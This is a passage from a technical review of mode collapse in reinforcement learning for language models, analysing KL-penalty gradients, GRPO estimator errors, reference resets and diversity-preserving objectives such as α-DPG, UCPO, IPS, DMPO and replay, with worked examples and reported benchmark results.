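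With so few sequences, Dymetman could compute the penalized objective and its gradient exactly. The table shows where training ended.

| 1/β | β | Most likely sequences |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 000 at 37%, the rest spread over about 19 sequences |
| 5 | 0.2 | 000 at 63%, 111 at 20%, 222 at 14% |
| 10 | 0.1 | 000 at 97% |
| 100 | 0.01 | 000 at 99.6% |

At 1/β = 5, three sequences hold 97% of the probability, and at 1/β = 10 a single sequence does. Dymetman repeated the experiment with eight randomly generated references and found the same pattern.

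Dymetman's explanation is that a smaller β gives more weight to accuracy, and that the most accurate policies this model can represent put their probability on very few sequences. Six of the nine correct sequences disappear because a policy that is always correct must be able to infer the first token from the middle one. It can therefore use only one correct sequence for each middle token, or three in all.

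When the policy fell from three sequences to one at 1/β = 10, training missed a better policy that the model could represent. The model can produce 000, 111 and 222 in any proportions and still be correct every time. Dymetman's figures imply that 000 has about 33% of the conditioned reference and the three sequences together about 51%. A policy that uses all three in the reference's proportions is therefore log(0.51/0.33), or about 0.44 nats, closer to the reference than one that always writes 000, so it scores higher at every β above zero. At 1/β = 5, training had found nearly those proportions, with 000 at 65% of the three.

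In Dymetman's comparison, minimizing KL(π_c‖π) directly can bring the same model much closer to the conditioned reference, but the resulting policy is correct only 39% of the time.

A transformer can look back at every earlier token, so it doesn't have this particular limit. Its difficulty is that it must build the conditioned reference one token at a time. If V is the probability that the reference will finish correctly from a given prefix, then

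π_c(token | prefix) = π_ref(token | prefix) × V(prefix with the token) / V(prefix).

To match the conditioned reference, the model has to know at every step how likely each continuation is to succeed. For a long proof, that can be harder than writing one correct solution. Dymetman cites earlier results proving that, for some simple verifiers, no standard autoregressive model can match the conditioned reference. Also, if a model can't remove the errors from a weaker strategy, even a small gap in success rates outweighs a small penalty.

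### A target that training does not reach

Dymetman also tried a policy that takes all earlier tokens as input and can represent the conditioned reference exactly. Training that started from the reference still collapsed when β was small. Starting from a solution trained at a moderate β greatly reduced the collapse. He calls this an optimization gap but does not explain it. The ordinary gradient from the earlier section may explain how it arises.

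With one logit per response, the penalized gradient changes the logit of response i at the rate

π_i [v_i − p − β(log(π_i/π_ref,i) − KL(π‖π_ref))].

The factor π_i multiplies the penalty as well as the reward. In the running example, unpenalized training reached a pass rate of 99.98% with 98% of the probability on A and 1.4% on B. Adding a penalty with β = 0.001 at that point raises B's logit at a rate of about 0.00005. At the start of training, the reward raised B's logit at 0.048, about 900 times as fast. A small penalty therefore barely slows the collapse, and afterwards the responses it acts on are too rare for it to change their probabilities quickly.

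If the policy can represent any distribution, the penalized objective has no suboptimal local maxima, so training with exact gradients would eventually return it to 50/30/20. That could take far longer than any real training run, and a model trained on sampled responses would first have to produce B and C often enough to learn from them.

This also explains why Dymetman's second starting point worked better. At a moderate β, the penalty is strong enough to hold the ratios steady while the pass rate rises. When β then falls, few errors remain, so the reward has little left to amplify. His experiment suggests lowering β gradually during training, but it involved only 27 sequences, and he did not pursue the idea further.

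### What the code differentiates

Even with a suitable β, the code may not compute the gradient of the KL penalty. In *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*, Tang and Munos (2025) found this problem in several open-source projects and in the published pseudocode for GRPO.

Let k(y) be any estimate whose average over responses from the policy equals the divergence. The policy enters that average twice, once through k and once through the choice of responses, so the product rule gives

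∇E[k] = E[∇k] + E[k ∇log π].

If the code adds k to the loss, automatic differentiation produces only the first term, because it can't differentiate through the sampling. If the code subtracts k from the reward, the policy-gradient algorithm produces only the second term.

The simplest estimate of the KL divergence is k = log(π/π_ref). Its gradient is ∇log π, which averages to zero because the probabilities sum to one. When placed in the loss, this estimate therefore adds only noise and imposes no penalty. It gives exactly the intended gradient when placed in the reward, because the only term left out is the average of ∇log π, which is zero.

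GRPO uses k = r − log r − 1, where r = π_ref/π. In the loss, as an earlier section showed, its average gradient is that of the reversed divergence, KL(π_ref‖π). In the reward, the average is

E[(r − log r − 1)∇log π] = ∇KL(π‖π_ref) − ∇KL(π_ref‖π).

The minus sign is harmful because training now lowers one divergence and raises the other, KL(π_ref‖π), which grows without limit as the policy stops producing a response that the reference produces. The term would therefore reward the policy for dropping responses, although it is meant to hold the policy near the reference.

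A third estimate, half the square of log(π/π_ref), is a biased estimate of the divergence, but its gradient, log(π/π_ref)∇log π, has the correct average for a single choice. So how accurately an estimate measures the divergence doesn't determine whether its gradient is correct.

In *A Comedy of Estimators*, Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025) tested the first two estimates in both positions. They trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the MATH dataset with β between 0.05 and 1.

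| Estimate | Position | What the average gradient lowers | Training |
|---|---|---|---|
| log(π/π_ref) | Reward | KL(π‖π_ref), as intended | Stable |
| log(π/π_ref) | Loss | Nothing | Often unstable |
| r − log r − 1 | Loss | KL(π_ref‖π), token by token | Stable |
| r − log r − 1 | Reward | KL(π‖π_ref) − KL(π_ref‖π), token by token | Partial or complete collapse at every β |

Of the two stable versions, the one with the correct gradient scored higher. At β = 0.05, its relative gain over GRPO's usual version averaged 6% on mathematics and 19% on college science questions for Qwen, and 16% and 4% for Llama. In both versions, a smaller β gave higher accuracy.

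Shah and colleagues also trained Qwen3-4B on Countdown with responses from policies several updates old. Both stable versions of the penalty, with β = 0.005, prevented the instability that appeared without one. Countdown solutions can be counted, but Shah and colleagues measured only accuracy, so these runs don't show whether the correct gradient preserves more solutions.

Tang and Munos found that the error matters more as the policy moves further from the reference. When they trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on MATH with β = 0.001, GRPO's usual version and the correct gradient reached similar rewards at similar distances from the reference. The two directions of KL are nearly equal when the policy is close to the reference. They then trained an 8-billion-parameter model to imitate a 70-billion-parameter one, a task that starts with a large divergence. The correct gradient reduced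 KL(π‖π_ref), but GRPO's version did little to reduce it. Long reinforcement learning runs may be closer to the second case, though Tang and Munos didn't test one.

### Charging each token only for its own divergence

Tang and Munos identify a further error that is specific to sequences. An early token affects which tokens come later, and so affects how far the rest of the response departs from the reference. The full gradient charges each token with the log-ratios of all the tokens from that point on:

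Σ_t ∇log π(y_t) × Σ_{s≥t} log[π(y_s)/π_ref(y_s)],

where every probability is conditional on the earlier tokens. A penalty in the loss charges each token only with its own log-ratio. This omission can change the relative weights of correct responses, even when the gradient at each token is otherwise correct.

Suppose that in the running example A has its own opening token, while B, C and the wrong answer share another. The reference chooses A's opening 10% of the time and the shared one 90% of the time. Suppose also that training adjusts each next-token probability separately and reaches the point where its average update is zero. As β shrinks toward zero, the three versions of the gradient lead to these policies:

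| Gradient of the penalty | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full gradient for whole responses | 50% | 30% | 20% |
| KL(π‖π_ref), each token charged separately | 10% | 54% | 36% |
| GRPO's usual version in the loss | 28% | 43% | 29% |

In the second row, the policy learns to avoid the wrong answer after the shared opening, so both openings lead to a correct answer almost every time. The reward then no longer favors either opening, and the penalty on the opening token returns the policy to the reference's 10/90 split between them. But avoiding the wrong answer after the shared opening adds log 9, or 2.2 nats, of divergence. The full gradient includes this later divergence when it updates the opening token, which multiplies the odds of A's opening over the shared one by nine and restores 50/30/20.

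With the full gradient, the penalty preserves the reference's relative weights on correct responses. When each token's update counts only that token's own penalty and ignores the penalties on later tokens, it tends to preserve how often the reference chose each opening, including openings that mostly led to errors. In this example, A goes from 1.67 times as likely as B to less likely than B, even though every policy in the table is always correct.

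*DeepSeek-V3.2*'s correction, which multiplies each token's estimate by a probability ratio, restores the intended direction of KL. Shah and colleagues say this kind of correction gives the right gradient for the token-level divergence, but they study the divergence over whole responses. In the example, the correction would move the policy from the third row to the second, further from the reference's weights. For GRPO, Zang recommends computing each token's divergence exactly over the whole vocabulary. Tang and Munos make a similar point about this method, which removes sampling noise but still leaves out the effect on later tokens.

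Putting the log-ratio in the reward and crediting each token with all the reward that follows it solves this problem. PPO did this before GRPO moved the penalty into the loss. DeepSeek objected that a penalty in the reward accumulates over long responses and so favors short ones. That can happen during training, but the accumulated penalty is part of the true divergence. At the optimum, it favors no length, because every correct response has the same total log-ratio, log(p/P), where p is the policy's pass rate and P is the reference's.

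### A reference that moves

Some recipes, including DeepSeek's for R1, periodically replace the reference with the current policy. If every stage reached its optimum, this would do no harm to the relative weights. Each stage would multiply the previous policy's probabilities by exp(v(y)/β) and rescale them, so after n stages the result would be

π_n(y) ∝ π_0(y) exp(n·v(y)/β).

This is the optimum for the original reference with the penalty's coefficient reduced to β/n. Correct responses would still keep their original ratios.

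Real training changes the ratios along the way, and after each reset, the penalty pulls toward the changed ratios instead of the original ones. In the running example, the ordinary gradient has moved the split from 50/30/20 to about 60/26/15 by the time the pass rate reaches 60%. If the developer resets the reference at that point, even a perfect penalty will pull the policy toward 60/26/15 from then on. With the original reference, it would still pull the policy back toward 50/30/20.

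Small changes also compound across resets, and R1-Zero's reference was reset about 25 times. If A's lead over B grew by only 5% between resets, it would rise from 1.67 to 5.6 over the run, but the penalty would never measure more than the latest 5%. The effect is worse for a solution that has almost disappeared by the time of a reset, because the penalty then discourages its return.

This argument from the formula hasn't been tested directly. ModeBench kept the starting model as its reference throughout, so resets can't explain the losses in its sweep. Shah and colleagues mention earlier work in which regular resets closed the performance gap between training with and without a penalty. That would make sense if resets weaken the penalty, but it isn't evidence about variety. A direct test would be to train two models with the same β, reset the reference for only one, and compare their PCMD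 on the same problems.

### Solutions that were rare to begin with

Two papers draw opposite conclusions from the formula for the optimum. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* proves that the penalized optimum gives every possible action a probability above zero, and concludes that the policy can't collapse. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) argue in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* that with a small β and equal rewards for correct answers, the optimum itself concentrates its probability. In their analysis, neither changing the direction of the KL nor using a better training algorithm prevents this.

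Requiring only a probability above zero guarantees very little. A policy that gives A 99.9999% and splits the rest among everything else meets that requirement, and so does any softmax policy trained without a penalty.

The objection from GX-Chen and colleagues is stronger. Suppose the running example has a fourth correct solution, D, which the reference produces once in 10,000 attempts. D's share of the conditioned reference is then 0.05%, or one response in 2,000. With 16 samples per prompt, fewer than one group in a hundred would contain it. The penalty would also do little to preserve this share. Dropping a solution with share q of the conditioned reference adds only log(1/(1 − q)) nats of divergence, which is about 0.0005 for D. At β = 0.04, keeping D raises the objective by only 0.00002.

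Perfect optimization would not change this. Dang and colleagues prove the same limit by analyzing training, showing that their penalized policy can't end up more diverse than it began. ModeBench's MathIR results may be an example, where PCMD is only 0.099 even under the strongest penalty.

But the optimum is exactly as concentrated as the reference's correct responses are, so "designed to mode collapse" does not describe every case. In the running example, the optimum keeps three common solutions, and on PantryPlan a penalized model kept a PCMD of 0.931. The 50/30/20 split is a counterexample to the claim in an online write-up, *kl collapse*, that with 0/1 rewards and a small β the best policy is always unimodal and "binary rewards structurally forbid" diversity.

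One reply to the objection is that conditioning on success, by definition, keeps rare solutions rare. A and D both pass the verifier, which gives no reason to change the odds between them, just as learning that a die roll was even gives no reason to favor a 2 over a 6. An objective that made D as common as A would need a preference that doesn't come from the verifier.

The reply shows that the penalty is working as intended, but not that the reference's proportions are worth keeping. Some may carry useful information, for instance if the reference avoids a method that is clumsy or hard to explain. Others are accidents of the training data, such as a habit of favoring one valid graph coloring over another, and a perfect penalty would preserve both kinds. A developer who wants D more often must start from a reference that already writes it, or reward something besides correctness.

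## Which objectives set the weights among correct solutions directly?

A developer can choose a distribution over correct solutions and train the policy toward it, instead of penalizing distance from the reference. Some methods train the policy toward the reference's proportions, which are 50% A, 30% B and 20% C in the running example. Others use equal shares or shares proportional to reward. These targets conflict unless the reference is already even, so a result that meets one method's target can miss another's.

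### Why the direction of the divergence matters

A developer who wants the reference's proportions could try to minimize KL(π‖π_c), the divergence between the policy π and the conditioned reference π_c. But this divergence is infinite for any policy that can make a mistake, because π_c gives wrong responses zero probability, so a policy that fails once in a billion attempts gets the same score as one that always fails.

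Dymetman notes that the opposite direction avoids this problem, because KL(π_c‖π) averages only over correct responses and the policy gives each of those some probability. If p is the policy's pass rate and π⁺ is the policy restricted to correct responses and rescaled, then

KL(π_c‖π) = log(1/p) + KL(π_c‖π⁺).

The first term falls as accuracy rises, and the second is zero only when the policy keeps the reference's relative weights.

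This measure heavily penalizes losing a solution. The collapsed policy that the ordinary gradient reached earlier, with 98% of the probability on A and 1.4% on B, is 1.26 nats from the target. A policy with exact 50/30/20 proportions among its correct solutions would be closer even if it were wrong 70% of the time. This direction also restores lost solutions much more strongly than the KL penalty does. In the collapsed policy, its gradient raises B's logit at a rate of 0.286 (B's target share minus its current probability), compared with about 0.00005 for the KL penalty at β = 0.001.

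### α-DPG

Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues (2025), in *Whatever Remains Must Be True*, use a family of divergences that lies between the two directions. Their method, α-DPG, approaches KL(π_c‖π) as α goes to 0 and KL(π‖π_c) as α goes to 1. It samples responses from the policy and gives each one the score

(π_c(y)/π(y))^(1−α) − 1,

with a cap of 10. The update then raises the probability of responses that score above the average for their prompt. Every wrong response scores −1, and a correct one scores higher the further it falls below its target share.

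In the collapsed policy at α = 0.25, B scores 8.7 and A scores −0.40, so training moves probability from A to B. At α = 0.999, their scores differ by less than 0.004, and the method is almost the same as plain policy gradient.

To compute π_c(y), α-DPG needs the reference's probability for each response and the reference's pass rate on the prompt. Kruszewski and colleagues estimate the pass rate from the responses they sample during training. If every sampled response were A, an importance-weighted estimate would be about 0.10 instead of 0.20. A would then appear to have the right share, so the update would correct nothing. α-DPG therefore still can't restore a lost solution until it appears in a sample.

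In the experiments, DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5-SFT, a 7-billion-parameter model, was trained to write proofs in Lean, a formal language whose checker verifies each proof. At α = 0.25, the method had the highest pass@256 of all those tested, and its pass@1 was well above the starting model's. It did better than GRPO with a strong KL penalty (β = 0.1) and a method that optimizes pass@k directly. At α = 0.999, it generally did better than GRPO without a penalty.

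If the model could represent π_c exactly, every α between 0 and 1 would have the same optimum, with perfect accuracy and the reference model's relative weights among correct solutions. The trade-off between pass@1 and pass@256 therefore comes from limits on the model or on training. Kruszewski and colleagues suggest raising α gradually to find out which, but they have not tried it.

Their measures of variety count the lemmas and proof steps across 256 attempts per problem, apparently including failed ones. They don't show whether correct proofs kept the reference's weights. The evidence also comes from one model and one task. Training was unstable at low α without the cap.

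### Forward-KL and Jensen-Shannon penalties

In *The Choice of Divergence*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) keep the usual reward but replace the KL penalty with forward KL, KL(π_ref‖π), or with the Jensen-Shannon (JS) divergence. Their method, DPH-RL, first samples eight responses per prompt from the reference model. If at least six are correct (seven for Qwen models), training drops the reward on that prompt and only minimizes the divergence. On all other prompts, it uses the reward with no divergence penalty.

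At the optimum, either divergence keeps A, B and C at 50/30/20, as the ordinary penalty does. But the reference model solves the example prompt only 20% of the time, so DPH-RL would apply no penalty on that prompt, and nothing would preserve the ratios.

DPH-RL keeps an easy prompt only if a new response from the reference is correct. The stored response is therefore a sample from π_c, the reference conditioned on correctness, so on these prompts the forward-KL version amounts to fine-tuning on samples from π_c. One response per prompt isn't enough to determine how common A should be relative to B, though many prompts together could preserve a general preference between methods.

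The choice of divergence matters more when strategies succeed at different rates. In the earlier geometry example, coordinates succeed 90% of the time and triangles 80%. The table adds JS and forward KL to that example and gives the odds of picking coordinates at the optimum.

| β | KL(π‖π_ref) | JS | Forward KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.2 | 2.2 | 1.2 |
| 0.04 | 12 | 440 | 5.2 |
| 0.001 | 3 × 10^43 | 2 × 10^87 | 200 |

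Forward KL becomes infinite if the policy never uses triangles, so even at β = 0.001 the policy still uses them in 0.5% of responses. The Jensen–Shannon (JS) divergence never exceeds log 2, and Huang and colleagues' result for JS penalties depends on this bound.

The experiments don't show the same gap. Li, Zhou and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on Bird, a set of database queries, and tested it on Bird and Spider, another such set. They also trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on mathematics. "Greedy" accuracy is measured by taking the model's most likely token at each step, and all figures are in percent.

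| Training | Bird, greedy | Bird, pass@16 | Spider, pass@16 | Qwen, average pass@k on math |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42.4 | 75.0 | 93.2 | 65.4 |
| GRPO | 58.5 | 67.7 | 80.6 | 67.7 |
| KL(π‖π_ref) penalty | 60.0 | 71.8 | 80.6 | 68.0 |
| DPH-RL, forward KL | 60.4 | 71.6 | 85.7 | 70.4 |
| DPH-RL, JS | 62.8 | 72.4 | 84.1 | 70.7 |

On Bird, the ordinary KL penalty preserved pass@16 as well as forward KL did. DPH-RL has a clearer advantage on Spider and in mathematics, but the source of that advantage is uncertain because the runs differed in more than the type of penalty. The ordinary penalty used a coefficient of 0.01 and the JS penalty 0.2, and DPH-RL also removes the reward on easy prompts. Another run applied both the JS penalty and the reward to every prompt. Its pass@16 on Bird rose to 76.6%, above the starting model's, but its greedy accuracy fell to 57.4%, below plain GRPO's.

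Two related methods take their proportions from the policy during training. Lochab and colleagues describe LAD, which is meant to preserve the previous policy's proportions at each update. *DyJR* (2026) stores the policy's past successes and trains toward them with a loss modeled on JS. Small changes in the proportions could accumulate in both methods, as they can when a developer repeatedly resets the reference.

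### Equal shares in the objective

Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization (UCPO), from Lochab and colleagues, maximizes

log p − τ KL(u‖π⁺),

where u gives every correct response the same probability and τ sets the strength of the second term. For any τ above zero, the unique optimum in the example is one third each for A, B and C.

The gradient weights each correct response by (1 − τ)π⁺(y) + τu(y). At τ = 0.5, A, B and C start with weights of 0.42, 0.32 and 0.27 instead of 0.50, 0.30 and 0.20. With a separate logit for each response, the log-ratio of A to B changes at the rate

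(π⁺(A) − π⁺(B))(1 − τ − p).

A's lead therefore grows until the pass rate reaches 1 − τ, and then shrinks.

The practical algorithm doesn't quite follow this gradient. It takes the total positive advantage that GRPO would give to the correct responses in a group and divides it among them according to the new weights. Because GRPO has already subtracted the mean reward, A's lead now grows on average in proportion to (1 − τ)(π⁺(A) − π⁺(B)), so any τ below 1 slows its growth but never reverses it. When all the responses in a group are correct, there is no advantage to redistribute. In this simple setting, then, the algorithm delays concentration but does not lead to equal thirds.

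Long responses are also a problem because the new weights depend on the inverse of each response's probability, and the log-probabilities of two long solutions can easily differ by 20 nats. Without some correction for length, the least likely response in the group would get nearly all of the τ share.

Lochab and colleagues trained three models on 10,000 mathematics problems with β = 0. Compared with GRPO, UCPO raised average pass@64 on five benchmarks by 3.5 to 4.8 points, while pass@1 changed by −2.0 to +0.2 points. The best competing method was often close to UCPO. For example, on the 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, an entropy bonus applied to the advantages reached 83.1% at pass@64, compared with 83.3% for UCPO.

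One measure of variety among correct responses is the share of equations in each response that don't appear in the others for the same prompt. This share was 0.182 under GRPO, 0.215 under UCPO, and 0.154 with an ordinary entropy bonus. The comparison has no figure for the starting models, so UCPO may have increased their variety or only reduced it less than GRPO did.

### Dividing the reward by frequency

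Inverse probability scaling (IPS), from *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, divides each reward by the probability of the outcome that earned it. When each outcome has its own logit, the logit of outcome i changes at the rate r_i − π_i Σr, where r_i is its reward and the sum covers all outcomes. At the start of the example, this rate is 0.70 for A, 0.82 for B and 0.88 for C, so A's lead shrinks from the first step, and training converges to a probability of one third for each.

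In practice, IPS estimates each outcome's probability from its frequency in the group. Suppose that four of eight responses give A, two give B and two are wrong. GRPO gives every correct response the same advantage, so A gets twice as much reinforcement as B in total. With IPS, each A gets a reward of 1/0.5 = 2 and each B gets 1/0.25 = 4. The mean reward is 2, so A has zero advantage, and the update raises B and lowers the wrong answers. A group of all-correct responses can also produce an update if it contains both A and B. If all eight are A, the rewards are equal and nothing changes.

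The paper tested IPS on HypoSpace, where a model proposes hypotheses that fit given data and the full list of valid ones is known. The comparison included FlowRL, which trains toward a distribution weighted by reward. All methods used a KL penalty. The table gives the percentage of valid hypotheses that each trained model found, averaged over five seeds.

| Method | Causal graphs | 3D structures | Boolean programs |
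|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 16.0 | 31.6 | 9.5 |
| FlowRL | 12.8 | 26.9 | 10.7 |
| IPS | 43.9 | 90.0 | 60.7 |

These are large gains, though this measure also rises with accuracy. The method sets a floor on the estimated frequency to prevent extreme rewards, and the results on causal graphs were sensitive to both this floor and the group size. Raising the floor from 0.1 to 0.2 improved the result from 27.5% to 42.0% with groups of eight, but lowered it from 35.3% to 25.6% with groups of 32.

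When rewards vary, the IPS target is proportional to reward. This is useful when each outcome's reward reflects its quality, but small rewards for wrong answers can add up. If 100 different wrong answers each earned 0.1 for correct formatting, together they would outweigh A, B and C, and the pass rate at the target would be 23%.

### Matching a distribution within each group

*Beyond Mode Collapse* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduces DMPO, which adds a distribution-matching term to GRPO. DMPO gives each response in a group a target share proportional to exp(r/α), where r is the response's reward. If a group contains A, B, C and the wrong answer once each, the target at α = 0.2 is about one third for each correct answer and 0.2% for the wrong one. The added term penalizes the squared difference between the target shares and the policy's own.

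DMPO calculates the policy's shares from the average log-probability per token, so equal shares mean equal probabilities only for responses of equal length. For example, a 100-token solution and a 200-token solution that both average −0.1 per token have equal shares, but the policy is about 22,000 times as likely to produce the shorter one.

Li, Li and colleagues blame GRPO's collapse on the direction of KL that it implicitly minimizes, and they describe its target as a single best response. But when correct responses all earn the same reward, that target is the optimum of the entropy-bonus objective, which tends toward equal probability for each of them, so the collapse must have another cause.

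Models trained with DMPO found better solutions than those trained with GRPO on optimization problems such as finding short routes. The score, which compares each solution with a near-optimal one, rose from 40.1% with GRPO to 43.9% with DMPO on text problems, and from 38.4% to 43.1% on visual ones. This suggests that the DMPO models explored more, but the scores don't measure how many different good solutions they kept.

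### Replaying one example of each solution

Replay, the method in *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR*, stores one response for each solution mode found during training. It adds a supervised loss that averages −log π(y)/|y| over the stored responses, where |y| is the length in tokens. If A, B and C are all stored and equally long, this loss is lowest when each has probability one third. If B were half as long as the others, the loss would be lowest with 50% on B and 25% on each of the others. If training had never found C, the loss would not include it.

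Replay can restore a solution that the policy has stopped producing, because it doesn't depend on the policy continuing to sample that solution. But it requires a verifier that can tell solution modes apart, which is rarely available for written mathematics.

Another version tested in the paper replays each mode in proportion to how often the policy found it. Equal replay kept more variety, including about 0.6 more modes per problem on graph coloring, but average accuracy was the same. The accuracy gain over ordinary training therefore seems to come from replaying correct answers, and the extra variety from replaying each mode equally.

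### Which methods share a benchmark?

The paper compared replay with eight other approaches on the easiest level of ModeBench, using Qwen2.5-0.5B and five seeds. Replay ranked first on average for both pass@8 and variety, ahead of UCPO and the other approaches, most of which helped only on particular tasks. Adding replay to MaxRL raised pass@8 by 90% relative to Dr. GRPO and the effective number of modes by a factor of 1.9. The comparison didn't include α-DPG, DPH-RL, IPS or DMPO.

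The table compares each method with GRPO, or with Dr. GRPO for α-DPG and replay.

| Method | Target in the example | What it samples or stores | Models and tasks | Accuracy | Variety or coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| α-DPG | 50/30/20 | Policy responses; reference probabilities | 7B prover; Lean | Similar pass@1 at high α, lower at α = 0.25 | Highest pass@256 at α = 0.25 |
| DPH-RL (JS) | 50/30/20 if penalized; none at a 20% pass rate | Stored correct responses from the reference | Llama 8B, Qwen 7B; queries, math | Bird: 62.8% vs. 58.5% | Bird pass@16: 72.4% vs. 67.7% |
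| UCPO | Equal thirds | Policy responses | 1.5B to 7B; math | pass@1: −2.0 to +0.2 points | Equation variety: 0.215 vs. 0.182 |
| IPS | Equal thirds | Policy responses grouped by outcome | HypoSpace; molecules | Not separated from coverage | 44–90% of hypotheses vs. 10–32% |
| DMPO | Equal thirds at equal length | Policy responses | Optimization; math | Solution quality: 43.9% vs. 40.1% | Not measured by that score |
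| Replay with MaxRL | Equal thirds once all are found | One response per mode | 0.5B to 3B; ModeBench | pass@8 up 90% (0.5B) | 1.9 times as many effective modes (0.5B) |

We can't rank the methods from the last two columns because the models, tasks and measures differ. The direct comparisons support only ranking replay above UCPO on ModeBench and IPS above FlowRL on HypoSpace.

### Choosing a target

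Equal shares make sense when a user may need an alternative. Lochab and colleagues prove that if some correct answers might stop working, equal shares keep the most probability on working answers in the worst case. If A became unusable, a policy that always answers A would have no probability left on working answers, the 50/30/20 policy would have 50%, and equal thirds would have 67%. ModeBench includes such a test, which takes eight answers and then removes an ingredient or a color from the task. Models trained with replay were more likely to have an answer that still worked.

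Keeping the reference's proportions is safer than giving solutions equal shares when the verifier is imperfect or the solutions differ in ways it doesn't check. Suppose the verifier accepts three sound solutions and 97 flawed ones, and the flawed ones make up 0.1% of the conditioned reference. Keeping the reference's proportions leaves the flawed solutions at 0.1%, but equal shares would raise them to 97%. ModeBench also warns that a different solution can be risky or costly even if it passes.

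Neither target solves the problem of a reference that favors a poor solution. If A is correct but clumsy, it still gets half the probability under the conditioned reference and a third under equal shares. The developer can fine-tune the reference on better solutions first or give A a lower reward. With a reward of 0.5 for A and 1 for B and C, the IPS target gives A 20% and B and C 40% each. The optimum with a KL penalty at β = 0.1 reduces A to 0.7% and keeps B and C at their original ratio of three to two.
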